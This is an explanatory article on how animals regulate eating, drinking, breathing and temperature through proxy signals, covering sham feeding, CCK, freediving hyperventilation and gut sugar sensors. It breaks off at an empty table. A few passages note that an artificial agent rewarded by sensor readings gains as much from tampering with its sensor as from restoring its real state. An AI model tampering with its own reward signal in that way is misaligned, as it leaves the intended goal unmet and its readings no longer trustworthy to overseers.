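# Proxy signals of internal state: sham feeding, satiety signals and sensor tampering in homeostatic reward

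## True bodily states and the signals that stand in for them

An animal stays alive by keeping conditions inside its body, such as blood concentration, temperature and stored energy, within limits. The physiologist Walter Cannon named this regulation homeostasis in the 1920s, building on Claude Bernard's nineteenth-century idea that complex organisms keep a fairly constant internal environment while conditions outside change.

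Animals cannot directly measure some of the bodily conditions that matter most. No organ weighs the body's fat, and no receptor in the mouth or stomach detects how much water will have reached the tissues an hour from now. Animals instead regulate eating and drinking by quantities that usually go along with these conditions, such as sweetness on the tongue, stretch in the stomach wall or the level of a hormone in the blood. A measurable quantity used this way is a proxy signal, and the actual condition of the body that matters for survival is the internal state. The two do not always match. In sham feeding, for example, swallowed food drains out of the oesophagus or stomach, so the animal tastes a meal that its body hardly absorbs. Artificial agents with built-in needs have the same problem because they also act on sensor readings.

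### The parts of a regulator

*A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) breaks a homeostatic regulator into five parts. A sensor measures a variable, an error detector compares the measurement with a setpoint (the value the regulator acts to restore), a controller turns the difference into commands, and effectors (muscles, glands, blood vessels) carry them out. The response opposes the change that triggered it, so the regulator is a negative feedback loop. In this scheme, a variable counts as regulated only if the body has a sensor for it. Blood pressure is therefore regulated, but heart rate, which changes constantly to keep blood pressure steady, is not, because no sensor measures it.

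The setpoint is the least tangible of the five. Ramsay and Woods (2014), in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, treat it as a figure of speech, meaning that the animal behaves "as if" it had a reference value, which researchers infer from what the animal defends. The setpoint can also move. During a fever the defended temperature rises, and the body shivers to reach the new level. The body does not control every variable closely, either. Burggren and Wang (2026), in *Beyond canonical homeostasis*, argue that the textbook picture of narrow limits comes largely from a bias towards mammals, and even some mammals depart from it. When captive dolphins hold their breath, the pressure of carbon dioxide in their blood rises from 54 to 84 millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

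Interoception is the sensing of the body's interior. *The Coding Logic of Interoception* describes it as covering mechanical, chemical and thermal signals from sources including blood vessels, bone and body fluids. Drive, which turns these signals into motivation, is a number that grows with the distance between the internal state and its setpoint. The psychologist Clark Hull made drive central to his theory of motivation. Theories of learning usually leave it to the modeller to decide what makes an outcome rewarding. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) instead uses homeostatic reward, in which an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces drive. Food rewards a hungry animal because it brings the internal state nearer the setpoint, but the same food gives an overfed animal a negative reward because it pushes the state further away.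 Consistent with this, rats in a cold chamber learn to press a button that switches on a heat lamp (*Physiological and Behavioral Mechanisms of Thermoregulation in Mammals*).

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proved that an agent keeps its body stable by seeking this kind of reward. In their proof, drive is measured on the internal state itself. A real animal has to estimate that state through interoception, as Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is.

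### A regulator controls what it senses

A thermostat set to 20 °C whose thermometer reads 3 degrees too high will hold a room at 17 °C, because the thermometer shows 20 °C at that temperature. If an open window cools the room or a crowd warms it, the thermostat adjusts the heating until the room returns to 17 °C. The thermostat registers no error, since the reading matches the setpoint.

The general result comes from control theory, the engineering of self-correcting systems. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, derives it from two equations, one for how the system responds to error and one for how the surroundings, including the system's own output, affect its input. Together they show that when the system is working properly, the perceptual signal (its internal copy of the thing it controls) stays approximately equal to the reference signal. Both signals are inside the system,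 so the thing being controlled matches the reference only as far as the sensor is accurate. Powers, in *An Introduction to Perceptual Control Theory*, writes that a control system "'knows' only what it senses". In Marken's example, a pilot flying on instruments controls the displayed pitch and roll, which may differ from the aircraft's actual pitch and roll.

The body's temperature control behaves the same way. Hammel's *The Regulator of Body Temperature* (1966) describes dogs in which his group had implanted seven fine tubes around the front of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that responds to its own temperature. While a dog was awake in a room at 25 °C, the researchers ran water through the tubes, repeatedly alternating fifteen minutes at 41 °C with fifteen at 35 °C. The temperature at that spot swung between about 36 and 40.5 °C. When it rose, blood vessels in the ears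 opened and shed heat, and the dog's rectal temperature fell. When it dropped, the vessels closed and rectal temperature rose. The rest of the body had needed neither correction. Activating hypothalamic neurons directly can have a much larger effect. Scientific American's *Resetting the Body's Thermostat with a Molecular On/Off Switch* describes a mouse experiment in which a drug activated one set of these neurons and core temperature fell by about 7 °C.

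A room that settles at 17°C might have a thermostat set to 20°C with a thermometer that reads 3 degrees too high, or a thermostat set to 17°C with an accurate thermometer. An observer cannot tell which from the room's behaviour alone, because both systems would bring it back to 17°C after any disturbance. The same problem arises when an animal defends an unusual body weight or temperature, and solving it requires independent measurements of both the signal and the state.

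### Carbon dioxide in place of oxygen

The urge to breathe is a natural proxy signal whose failure can kill. The brain needs oxygen, but the urge follows carbon dioxide more closely. Carbon dioxide is usually a good proxy because the body makes it as it burns oxygen, and each normal breath exchanges one for the other. Baker, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *The physiology of survival*, list three main sources of the urge: a rise in carbon dioxide, a fall in oxygen, and the time the breathing muscles have been idle. Receptors in the brainstem respond to acidity, which rises with carbon dioxide. Receptors in the carotid arteries of the neck and in the arch of the aorta respond to both acidity and oxygen, but in an ordinary breath-hold the carbon dioxide signal tends to come first.

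Overbreathing disrupts the usual link between carbon dioxide and oxygen. *Toward a hyperventilation detection system in freediving* explains that fast, deep breaths before a dive remove a lot of carbon dioxide but raise arterial oxygen only slightly. In *Effects of hyperventilation on oxygenation, apnea breaking points, diving response, and spleen*, Pernett, Bergenhed and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in 18 volunteers with little or no diving experience. Each volunteer lay face down in a laboratory with only their face in cold water and held their breath five times for as long as they could. They did one series after normal breathing and another with 15 seconds of overbreathing before each hold.

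| Average over the series | Normal breathing | After overbreathing |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in exhaled air at the start | 29.0 mmHg | 17.4 mmHg |
| Onset of involuntary breathing movements | 89 s | 112 s |
| Length of breath-hold | 111 s | 133 s |
| Carbon dioxide in exhaled air at the end | 40.3 mmHg | 38.5 mmHg |
| Lowest blood oxygen saturation | 93.6% | 90.6% |

The volunteers gave up at almost the same carbon dioxide level in both series, but after overbreathing they took longer to reach it and had used more oxygen by then. Pernett and colleagues also compared oxygen saturation at the time when the normal-breathing hold ended, and found no difference (96.4% against 96.0%). So overbreathing delayed the carbon dioxide signal to breathe without making the body use oxygen faster. Average saturation stayed well above blackout levels, but by the fifth hold after overbreathing, it had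 fallen to 75% or lower in four of the volunteers.

Swimming underwater burns oxygen faster, and a swimmer can pass out before carbon dioxide has climbed back to the level that forces a breath. Baker and colleagues cite 66 such incidents from older case reports, along with an estimate that 15 of 60 snorkelling deaths in Australia happened this way. Depth causes a separate problem with the oxygen signal. At 10 metres, the pressure on the body is twice that at the surface, which doubles the pressure of oxygen in the lungs and pushes more of it into the blood. The blood's oxygen pressure then stays high while the total store of oxygen falls. As the diver ascends, the pressure halves, oxygen can flow out of the blood into the lungs, and the diver may lose consciousness near the surface.

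Experience does not seem to make the urge to breathe more accurate. *Advances in breath-hold diving research* cites a test in which elite divers and non-divers felt a similar urge to breathe when given air with added carbon dioxide. Trained divers differ more in how they respond to the urge. *Effects of hyperventilation on repeated breath-holding while in a fasting state* reports that non-divers usually stop holding their breath around the first involuntary contraction of the diaphragm, whereas divers have continued until their arterial oxygen was near 20 mmHg, below the roughly 27 mmHg at which people should in theory lose consciousness.

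### Why eating and drinking need early signals

The lag is longer for food and water. A drink may take a minute, but the water keeps passing from the gut into the blood long afterwards, and a meal takes hours to absorb. Suppose a person is half a litre short of water, drinks a quarter of a litre a minute, and stops only when the blood begins to recover, which takes ten minutes. By then the person has drunk two and a half litres. The brain has sensors for the concentration of the blood, but they detect the change too late to end the drink.

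The body's energy stores are also hard to measure because they are spread out, as fat in many depots and as glycogen (a storage form of glucose) in liver and muscle. Ramsay and Woods write that over weeks the body probably regulates fat "or a close correlate" of it. They describe experiments by George Collier in which rats changed the timing, size and number of their meals to suit the constraints he imposed and still kept a stable weight. Most meals start out of habit or opportunity, well before the body runs short of energy, so the body controls intake mainly through meal size. This requires a signal that can stop eating while most of the food is still in the gut.

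Overshoot matters more because surplus food can do harm. Woods called this the "eating paradox", because a meal that helps to maintain energy stores also raises blood glucose, the concentration of the blood and body temperature. Animals limit these changes by responding early. When they expect a meal, they release insulin before the glucose arrives, much as cold skin triggers a defence of core temperature before the core has cooled. Signals that arise before nutrients or water enter the blood are called pre-absorptive signals. Animals depend on them to end a meal or a drink early, but the signals only predict what will be absorbed and can be wrong.

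### Delay, bias and a broken link

A proxy signal can be delayed, can be biased, or can lose its link to the internal state, and each fault impairs regulation in a different way.

In a shower at the end of a long pipe, changes at the tap take time to reach the bather. While the water is still cold, the bather keeps turning up the heat, and then all the heat arrives at once. The skin senses the water temperature accurately, but that temperature reflects an earlier tap setting, so the bather overshoots and often then overcorrects toward cold.

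A biased signal still moves with the state but sits at the wrong level, as in the thermostat that holds a room at 17. Regulation is stable but settles at the wrong value. Overbreathing before a breath-hold is another example of bias. Carbon dioxide still climbs and triggers the urge to breathe, but it starts from a lower level. The more the diver has overbreathed, the larger the error.

When the link is broken, the signal no longer responds to the state. While water from Hammel's pump set the temperature of the dog's hypothalamus, the dog's falling body temperature could do little to correct the reading, so its ears kept shedding heat it needed. This is potentially the most dangerous of the failures because only something outside the loop can stop the error, whether another sensor, the limited strength of the effectors, or an experimenter turning off the pump.

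### Exploiting a signal and tampering with a sensor

Signals can be misleading by accident or because of what the animal or agent does. The animal or agent can cause the error in two ways. Proxy exploitation means raising a signal (or lowering it, where low is good) by its ordinary route, with the sensor intact, but without improving the state it stands for. Sensor tampering means changing the sensor or its reading so that the reading no longer depends on the state.

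Bathroom scales illustrate the difference between exploiting a proxy and tampering with a sensor. Someone who wants to lose fat and sits in a sauna before the weekly weighing is exploiting the proxy, because the scales measure weight correctly but the missing kilo is water. Someone who jams the dial at last month's figure is tampering. A practical test is to change the true state and see whether the reading changes. If the sauna-goer puts on five kilos of fat, the scales will show it, but the jammed dial will not move. By this test, the overbreathing diver is exploiting a signal, since the receptors work normally and carbon dioxide leaves by the usual route. Hammel's pump counts as tampering, although it damaged no receptor, because the water mostly determined the reading while the pump ran.

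An agent rewarded for the measured fall in drive gets the same reward from exploiting the signal as from tampering with the sensor, so it has no incentive to prefer eating that restores its bodily state over a false reading. Exploitation needs only an ordinary action, such as swallowing something sweet, that changes the signal more than the state. Tampering requires access to the sensor, which an animal mostly lacks without drugs or surgery. In a machine, the reading may be a number that the agent's own actions can overwrite.

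## Sham feeding: eating when the food is drained away

A few minutes into an ordinary meal, food has touched the tongue, stretched the stomach and begun to enter the small intestine. Any of these events could end the meal, but they happen too close together for an observer to tell which one does just by watching an animal eat. Sham feeding separates them by draining the swallowed food through a fistula, a surgical opening between a hollow organ and the skin. If signals from the mouth are enough to end a meal, the animal should stop eating at about the usual point.

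Physiologists now usually distinguish satiation, the process that ends a meal, from satiety, the lack of hunger that delays the next one. Much of the older sham-feeding literature uses "satiety" for both.

### The two fistulas

An oesophageal fistula is the more drastic operation. The surgeon cuts through the gullet in the neck and stitches each cut end to the skin as a separate opening. Whatever the animal swallows falls out of the upper opening and never reaches the stomach. The animal still sees, smells, tastes and chews its food, and the nerves between its brain and its stomach still work. To keep it nourished, its keepers have to put food directly into its stomach.

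A gastric fistula leaves the gullet intact. The surgeon stitches a short metal tube into the lowest part of the stomach and brings the other end out through the wall of the abdomen. With the tube capped, the animal eats and digests normally. To make it sham feed, the experimenter removes the cap, rinses out the stomach and offers liquid food, which drains out through the tube after the animal swallows it. The food touches the stomach wall but does not stretch it, and little or none of it enters the intestine. Since the cap can go back on, the same animal can eat a real meal one day and a sham meal the next.

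The weakness of the gastric method is that liquid can leak through the pylorus (the valve at the stomach's outlet) before it drains. Gibbs, Maddison and Rolls (1981), in *Satiety Role of the Small Intestine Examined in Sham-Feeding Rhesus Monkeys*, guarded against this by counting only tests in which more fluid came out of the tube than the animal had drunk. They also dried and weighed samples of the drainage to check that all the food had come back.

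### From Pavlov's dogs to the gastric-fistula rat

Physiologists had been making gastric fistulas, permanent openings into the stomach, in dogs since the 1840s. In 1889 the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov and his colleague Schumow-Simanowski took a dog with a gastric fistula and also cut its gullet, so that food it swallowed fell out at the neck. Pavlov wanted pure gastric juice, and his lectures, *The Work of the Digestive Glands* (Pawlow, 1902, an older spelling of his name), describe how he got it. About five minutes after he gave the dog meat, juice began to run from its empty stomach, and five minutes later he had collected 20 cubic centimetres. When he cut the vagus nerves, which connect the brain to the stomach and other organs, the dog still ate greedily but no juice came. The sight, taste and anticipation of food had evidently been stimulating the stomach through these nerves.

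Pavlov was not studying what ends a meal, but he mentions that some of his dogs ate in this way for five or six hours without tiring of it. This suggests that, at least when it came to stopping, the dogs did not respond as if they had eaten. His translator, however, noted that "make-believe feeding" would be closer to the Russian term, because from the dog's point of view it has eaten.

In 1949 Janowitz and Grossman confirmed that dogs with an opened gullet eat for much longer than normal. James later followed one dog for two years and found that its sham intake stayed high throughout. The one exception was a 1951 report by the drive theorist Clark Hull and his colleagues, in which a dog that at first sham fed eagerly gradually stopped. This fit Hull's theory, which predicts that eating loses its appeal if it never relieves a need. But the result came from one animal, and Gibbs and colleagues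 wrote thirty years later that nobody had repeated it in any species. Monkeys that Gibbs and a colleague had tested often over periods of a year showed no sign of losing interest.

The rat became the standard subject in the 1970s. A rat normally stops eating within about ten minutes, grooms itself briefly and then usually sleeps. *Cholecystokinin elicits satiety in rats with open gastric fistulas* (Gibbs, Young and Smith, 1973) defined satiety as this whole sequence. The definition is stricter than a pause in eating, because a rat that stops out of nausea or fright is unlikely to groom and fall asleep. In 1974 Young, Gibbs, Antin, Holt and Smith published the experiment that textbooks still draw on. They kept rats without food for 17 hours, opened their gastric fistulas and offered them a liquid diet, and the rats did not stop eating during a two-hour test.

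### Stopping a sham meal with food in the gut or with CCK

Gerard Smith and James Gibbs wanted to find what ends a meal. In *Gibbs and Smith and CCK Satiation* (Smith and Gibbs, 2014), they recall that there were two candidates in 1972, a rise in the brain's use of glucose and the stretching of the stomach. Their own experiments had just weakened the case for glucose, and they doubted that stretch could be the only mechanism for something so important. They turned to hormones that the intestine releases during a meal, beginning with cholecystokinin (CCK), which is released when food reaches the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine.

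Smith and Gibbs first injected CCK into the abdomens of rats that were eating normally. The rats ate smaller meals, and larger doses had a larger effect. A drug can reduce eating by making an animal ill, so they ran two checks. The rats drank as much water as before, which a generally sick rat might not do. And when the researchers paired the same doses with the taste of saccharin, the rats did not learn to avoid saccharin, which they would have done if the injections had made them nauseous.

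When a rat eats with its gastric fistula open, its stomach doesn't stretch and its duodenum doesn't release CCK. Researchers restored intestinal signals while leaving the stomach empty. In one experiment they ran liquid diet straight into the duodenum of a sham-feeding rat, and in another they injected CCK before the sham meal. Both treatments ended the sham feeding, and the rats groomed and rested as they would after a real meal.

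This shows that CCK can end a meal when the stomach is empty, but not that a lack of CCK is why sham-fed rats keep eating. An open fistula also keeps food from triggering the other intestinal hormones, as Smith and Gibbs acknowledge, and an injection may raise CCK in the blood higher than any meal would. The same group avoided the dose problem by making rhesus monkeys release their own CCK. They put the amino acid L-phenylalanine, which triggers this release, into the monkeys' stomachs, and the monkeys ate less over the next three hours. The same volume of D-phenylalanine, its mirror-image form, releases no CCK and did not reduce their intake. By 1992 Smith and Gibbs considered the evidence good enough to call satiation a normal function of CCK.

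Results in people were less consistent at first. In one early experiment, a rapid injection of CCK into a vein reduced eating, but a slow infusion increased it. The infusion dose was chosen to match the hormone's normal effects during digestion. Smith and Gibbs say it is uncertain whether CCK is useful for treating obesity.

*The controls of fat intake* reports that the taste and feel of oil in the mouth are also enough to keep rats sham feeding, although they absorb none of it. Fat infused into the intestine cuts the meal short before the body has absorbed the fat. The signals that sustain and end the meal therefore both arise before absorption, the first in the mouth and the second in the intestine.

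### Draining the stomach or the intestine in monkeys

Rats with an open gastric fistula lose signals from both the stomach and the intestine. To separate these signals, Gibbs and colleagues fitted four male rhesus monkeys (3 to 4 kilograms each) with one tube in the stomach and another in the duodenum, 2 centimetres beyond the pylorus. After a night without food, each monkey could drink a chocolate-flavoured liquid diet (1 kilocalorie per millilitre) from a spout for 40 minutes. The experimenters could open either tube to drain food away, or use the duodenal tube to put food in.

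| Tubes | Where food could act after swallowing | Result over 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Both closed | Stomach and intestine | About 300 ml, nearly all in the first 10 minutes |
| Duodenal tube open | Stomach, with little left in the intestine | 596 ml, eating throughout |
| Gastric tube open | Neither | 887 ml, eating almost throughout |
| Gastric tube open, 20 ml of food infused into the duodenum | Intestine only | No reliable reduction |
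| Gastric tube open, 40 ml infused | Intestine only | Stopped eating, then started again |
| Gastric tube open, 60 ml infused | Intestine only | Stopped eating, with no recovery before the test ended |

With both tubes closed, the monkeys ate fast for five minutes, slowed, and had nearly finished after ten. Then they groomed, looked around the cubicle and appeared to sleep. With the gastric tube open, they started at the same speed but kept going, and the experimenters described them as seemingly "locked" to the spout. They drank 2.9 times their normal meal.

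Infusing 40 ml of food into the duodenum, about 15% of a normal meal, stopped every monkey from eating even though its stomach was empty. The monkeys groomed and slept as usual, then woke suddenly and began to eat again. The same volume of salt water did little or nothing, so the cause was the food and not the filling of the duodenum. Gibbs and colleagues had not measured how much food normally leaves the stomach during a meal, so they could not say whether the intestine would ordinarily receive 40 ml by the time a monkey stops eating. They did X-ray two monkeys whose food contained barium, and found that some of the meal had already travelled well along the duodenum when eating ended.

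Draining the duodenum is harder to interpret, because it may also make the stomach empty faster. Food in the intestine normally slows the stomach's emptying, so removing it could leave the stomach less full, and the monkeys might then overeat because their stomachs were less stretched. But only 66% of the 596 ml they drank, twice their normal meal, came out of the duodenal tube. The other 200 ml or so, a good deal of food, was still in the stomach at the end. Stretch may have restrained the monkeys somewhat, since they drank less with the duodenal tube open than with the gastric tube open, but it did not stop them from eating.

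The stomach appears to play a larger part in ending meals in rats than in monkeys. When Davis and Campbell removed half of a milk meal from rats' stomachs, the rats began drinking again within about three minutes and replaced almost exactly the amount removed. Two other groups closed the pylorus so that no food could reach the intestine, and the rats still ate meals of normal size. To explain why these results differed from their own in monkeys, Gibbs and colleagues suggested that the species may differ, that either organ may be enough alone, or that the two may work together, with food in the intestine slowing the stomach's emptying so that stretch builds up. They doubted that this last explanation was complete, because their infusions had stopped monkeys from eating even when their stomachs were draining freely.

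The monkeys went on eating vigorously for four to eight minutes after an infusion had finished. Gibbs and colleagues took this as evidence that the infusion did not hurt, since a monkey in discomfort would have stopped sooner, and that the signal travels in the blood and not along a nerve. Work in rats, however, suggests that a nerve is involved. Smith, Jerome and colleagues (1981), in *Abdominal vagotomy blocks the satiety effect of cholecystokinin in the rat*, injected 1 to 8 micrograms of CCK per kilogram of body weight into rats whose vagus nerves they had cut in the abdomen. Cutting the nerves reduced or abolished the hormone's effect, whereas damaging the ventromedial hypothalamus, a brain region long linked to overeating, did not. Yox, Stokesberry and Ritter (1991), in *Vagotomy attenuates suppression of sham feeding induced by intestinal nutrients*, found that rats with cut vagus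 nerves no longer reduced their sham feeding when maltose (a sugar) or oleate (a component of fat) entered the intestine. Phenylalanine still had some effect, so at least one nutrient must have another route. The signal could involve both a hormone and a nerve if the intestine releases CCK, which then excites endings of the vagus nerve.

An infusion of 40 ml took five to eight minutes, and with the delay added, the monkeys stopped eating 9 to 16 minutes after they began. A monkey eating a real meal slows down after five minutes. If the intestine's signal is as slow in a real meal as it was in these tests, something quicker must help to end the meal. That could be the stomach, or what the animal has learned from earlier meals about how filling a food with this taste will be.

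### What a sham-fed animal has to unlearn

A rat that is new to sham feeding eats less than it will after several tests. Many accounts say that sham-fed animals never stop eating. Forsyth (1984), in a thesis on gut hormones, wrote that the deprived sham-feeding rat "feeds continuously and never sates". This describes the experienced rat fairly well but omits the increase in intake over the first tests.

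John Davis and Gerard Smith repeatedly let rats sham feed a strong sugar solution (0.8 molar sucrose, about 27 grams per 100 millilitres). Intake grew from one test to the next and then levelled off. In 1990 they reported that two real meals between the sham tests prevented this growth. If the rats had only been getting used to the apparatus, or to the odd feeling of an open fistula, their intake should have grown anyway. The real meals seem to have maintained something that the rats would have gradually lost through sham feeding.

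Conditioned satiety is a learned tendency to stop eating a food whose taste has predicted filling after-effects. It works like Pavlov's conditioning, with taste in place of the bell. When a rat eats normally, it tastes the food before feeling its effects in the gut. After enough meals, the taste alone makes the rat stop before those effects have fully developed. This learned response still limits how much the rat eats in the first sham test. But because no after-effects follow the taste, the rat loses the response over several tests and eats more. A real meal pairs the taste with its after-effects again.

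Davis, Smith and Miesner then tested in 1993 which after-effects of a meal rats learn from. They used rats whose pylorus they could close, so that food filled the stomach but went no further, and concluded that stimuli from beyond the pylorus are necessary for the normal control of meal size in both real and sham feeding. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that rats eat normal meals with the pylorus closed. One possible explanation is that a rat can still stop during a single closed-pylorus meal partly because of what it has learned about the taste, and that this learned effect fades if the intestine keeps receiving no food. In 1999 Davis and colleagues added that the growth in sham intake depends on how concentrated the sucrose is. This fits a learned effect, because a stronger solution has stronger after-effects for the rat to have learned. But a stronger solution is also sweeter,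 so the concentration result alone cannot show whether intake grows because the learned effect fades or because the sweetness increasingly drives the rat to keep eating.

Conditioned satiety has been difficult to show directly. Simbayi cites Smith and Gibbs, who judged in 1979 that only two studies had done so in rats, both by the psychologist David Booth. Booth gave rats one flavour in a concentrated starch food and another in a dilute one, then offered both flavours in foods of equal strength. The rats ate less of the flavour that had been paired with the concentrated food. The growth of sham feeding is useful further evidence because it shows conditioned satiety disappearing, whereas Booth showed it forming.

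Gastric bypass surgery shows the same learning in the opposite direction, with rats coming to eat less rather than more. The operation makes the stomach much smaller and joins it to a lower part of the small intestine, so food arrives there quickly and the gut responds more strongly to a meal. In *Meal Patterns and Food Choices of Female Rats Fed a Cafeteria-Style Diet*, Blonde, Price and colleagues (2021) gave 25 female rats a choice of five foods that varied in sugar and fat, before surgery and again weeks after it. Eleven had the bypass, and the rest had either a dummy operation or none. At their first meal of these foods after surgery, the bypass rats ate about as much as rats with the dummy operation, but from the second meal on they ate smaller meals. They had already been eating ordinary chow with the rerouted gut for weeks, so the large first meal suggests that they still expected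 these foods to have their old effects. Faster gut signals alone would have made the first meal small too. The bypass rats adjusted after one meal, whereas sham-feeding rats need several tests to reach their highest intake. Rats may learn faster from an unexpectedly strong after-effect than from a missing one, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle that.

The monkeys fit this account less well. One of the four was tested with its gastric tube open only once, yet Gibbs and colleagues describe its result as typical of the group, which drank almost three times the normal amount. Half of the monkeys had already been tested with the duodenal tube open, so this one may have had some practice. If it had not, then either monkeys rely less on learned satiety than rats do, or a night without food makes them override it.

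Sham feeding has limits even after the learned restraint has gone. The rats' intake levels off after several tests. Gibbs's monkeys slowed towards the end of their 40 minutes, and Pavlov's greediest dogs stopped after some hours. Tired jaws, boredom with one taste and remnants of the old learning could each contribute. Whatever the cause, the remaining restraint is weak, because an animal can still eat several times its normal meal.

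Smith (2001), in *John Davis and the meanings of licking*, describes the account of eating that Davis developed by recording how fast rats lick. Stimulation of the mouth encourages eating, stimulation of the stomach and intestine discourages it, and the size of the meal depends on the balance between them, which experience can shift. In this account, taste keeps the animal eating, but through learning it also helps to end the meal. Sham feeding weakens only this learned effect. After many tests in which the sugar solution has supplied almost no energy, rats still find it attractive, but its taste becomes less effective at ending the meal, so they eat too much.

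In the terms used for the freediver and the bathroom scales, sham feeding is a case of an exploited proxy, since the tongue correctly detects the sugar. But a surgeon, not the animal, arranged for the sugar to go to waste. Infusing CCK comes closer to tampering, because while the drug lasts, the hormone's level in the blood depends mainly on the dose and hardly at all on what is in the gut.

### Chewing and spitting in people

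Researchers can imitate sham feeding in people without surgery. In modified sham feeding, a volunteer smells, tastes and chews food, then spits it out instead of swallowing. This keeps the mouth's signals but removes swallowing and everything after it, so it leaves out slightly more of the normal eating process than either fistula does.

These studies show most clearly how early the body starts to respond to food. Chewing without swallowing increases the flow of saliva and pancreatic juice and makes the gut release hormones, much as Pavlov's dogs produced gastric juice for meat that fell out through an opening in the neck. Surgeons have tried giving patients chewing gum, a mild form of sham feeding, to help the bowel start working again after an operation. In 1878, before Pavlov's experiment, the French physiologist Charles Richet studied a patient with a blocked gullet and an opening in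 the stomach, and saw pure gastric juice appear soon after the patient tasted something sweet or acid.

Chewing and spitting is less informative than sham feeding with a fistula about what ends a meal. A rat with an open fistula can eat until it stops, and the experiment measures the point at which it does. A volunteer usually chews for a time set by the experimenter and knows that none of the food will reach the stomach, so their expectations about the meal differ from the start. If volunteers then eat less or report less hunger, the cause could also be boredom with the taste or fatigue from chewing.

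A more revealing human case is a woman with an opening in her stomach, whom the physician Jacob Helm treated between 1797 and 1802. Gibbs and colleagues recount that she could keep hunger away by putting small amounts of food through the opening every four hours, without tasting it. Pavlov's dogs, by contrast, tasted their food and kept eating for hours.

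## Sweetness without calories and calories without taste

A sham-fed rat tastes food that never reaches its intestine. Researchers can also put nutrients straight into the stomach, so that the animal absorbs food it has not tasted. Or, without altering the gut, they can offer a sweetener such as saccharin, which supplies no energy. Comparing the results shows how much an animal's liking for a taste depends on what happens after it swallows.

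### Learning to like a flavour from the stomach

In 1962 Epstein and Teitelbaum reported that rats would press a bar to pump liquid food through a nasal tube into the stomach, which seemed to show that rats will work for food they cannot taste. *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* (Sclafani, 2016) recounts how Holman, who at first could not repeat the result, found out why. Epstein and Teitelbaum had refrigerated the food, so the rats could feel the cold passing down the throat. When Holman warmed the food, or ran the tube under the skin to bypass the throat, rats were much less likely to press. The few that did press licked and gnawed the bar as if eating it, and the rats did not press for food when a retractable bar left them little chance to lick. They did press if a weak saccharin solution came with each infusion, although they would not press for the saccharin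 alone. Holman concluded that food in the stomach is probably not a reward in itself but makes the accompanying sensations in the mouth more rewarding.

Holman then let hungry rats drink a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes and immediately gave them an eggnog diet through a stomach tube. On alternate days they drank a different flavour and received water through the tube. Afterwards he offered both flavours without infusions. The rats took about 65% of their drink from the flavour that had come before the eggnog (50% would be indifference), but this preference disappeared after the first 20 minutes.

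Twenty years later Sclafani and Nissenbaum obtained a much stronger effect with all-day sessions in which a pump delivered maltodextrin, a carbohydrate made from starch, into a rat's stomach whenever it drank one of the flavours. That flavour came to make up 96% of what the rats drank. In these and later tests the preference lasted for 4 to 40 days after the maltodextrin stopped. The learned restraint that limits a rat's first sham meals fades within several tests, so a rat's memory that a flavour is worth drinking may outlast its memory that the flavour is filling.

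Sclafani's rats also had unlimited chow. Holman had presented his experiment as a test of Hull's drive theory, but Sclafani's rats learned without being short of food. Correcting an energy deficit may strengthen the learning in hungry animals, but the learning does not require it.

Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning of food preferences*, report that stomach infusions of glucose-based carbohydrates usually produce flavour preferences of 70 to 90% in rats and mice. Infusions are a better test than mixing a flavour into sugar water, because animals also learn to like a flavour they have tasted with something sweet. The infusions can even turn an inborn aversion to a bitter or sour taste into a strong preference.

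### Mice that cannot taste sugar

Taste can also be removed genetically. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) used mice that could not taste sweetness because they lacked TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need to respond to it. The mice drank normally, so the sugar still passed through the mouth, and they developed a strong preference for sucrose. According to Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste*, they preferred sugar water to plain water within about ten minutes. They never came to prefer water with sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener that normal mice liked.

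Sucrose also released dopamine in the sweet-blind mice's ventral striatum, a brain region involved in reward. Researchers usually associate dopamine release there with food that tastes good. De Araujo and colleagues concluded that the mice preferred sucrose for its calories. But sucralose and sucrose differ in chemistry as well as in energy, so the comparison could not show which difference the gut detects.

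### A sugar sensor in the gut

Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, gave mice a choice between glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K, at strengths the mice found equally attractive. At first the mice drank from both bottles at similar rates. After two days they drank almost only glucose, and mice that could not taste sweetness made the same switch.

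The mice also made this switch for MDG, a modified glucose that the body cannot use for energy. MDG enters the cells of the gut lining through SGLT1, the same transport protein that carries glucose. Fructose supplies energy but enters by a different protein, and mice did not learn to prefer it. The gut therefore has its own proxy signal for energy, which depends on the shape of the molecule and can respond to a sugar that provides no energy or miss one that does. A mouse that drinks MDG exploits this proxy just as a rat drinking saccharin exploits sweetness. Energy may still make some difference, because glucose produces stronger preferences than MDG. Berthoud and colleagues suggest that this could be because glucose also triggers dopamine release after it enters the blood.

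The signal travels from the gut through the vagus nerve to a group of cells in the brainstem. When Tan and colleagues infused glucose into the intestine, these cells became active, but they stopped responding after the vagus nerves were cut on both sides. In other mice, the researchers used a toxin to stop the brainstem cells from passing on their signals. These mice still chose glucose or acesulfame K over water, but they did not learn to prefer glucose to the sweetener.

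The researchers also activated the brainstem cells artificially, after genetically altering them to respond to a drug. Mice given a choice between grape and cherry drinks initially preferred the sweeter one. The researchers then added the drug to the less sweet drink, and after 48 hours the mice preferred that one. This is closer to sensor tampering than to proxy exploitation, because the drug activated the cells whether or not there was sugar in the gut.

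Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, identified cells in the gut that start the signal. These neuropod cells sit in the lining of the duodenum and connect directly to the vagus nerve. They respond to both sugar and sucralose, but release different chemical messengers, glutamate for sugar and ATP for sucralose. Buchanan and colleagues genetically altered the cells to shut down in response to light, so that they could silence them in freely moving mice that had already learned to prefer sucrose. They built a flexible optical fibre to deliver the light because rigid fibres pierced the intestine. In a separate experiment, they blocked glutamate receptors inside the duodenum.

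| Intervention | Share of drinking measured | Comparison | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
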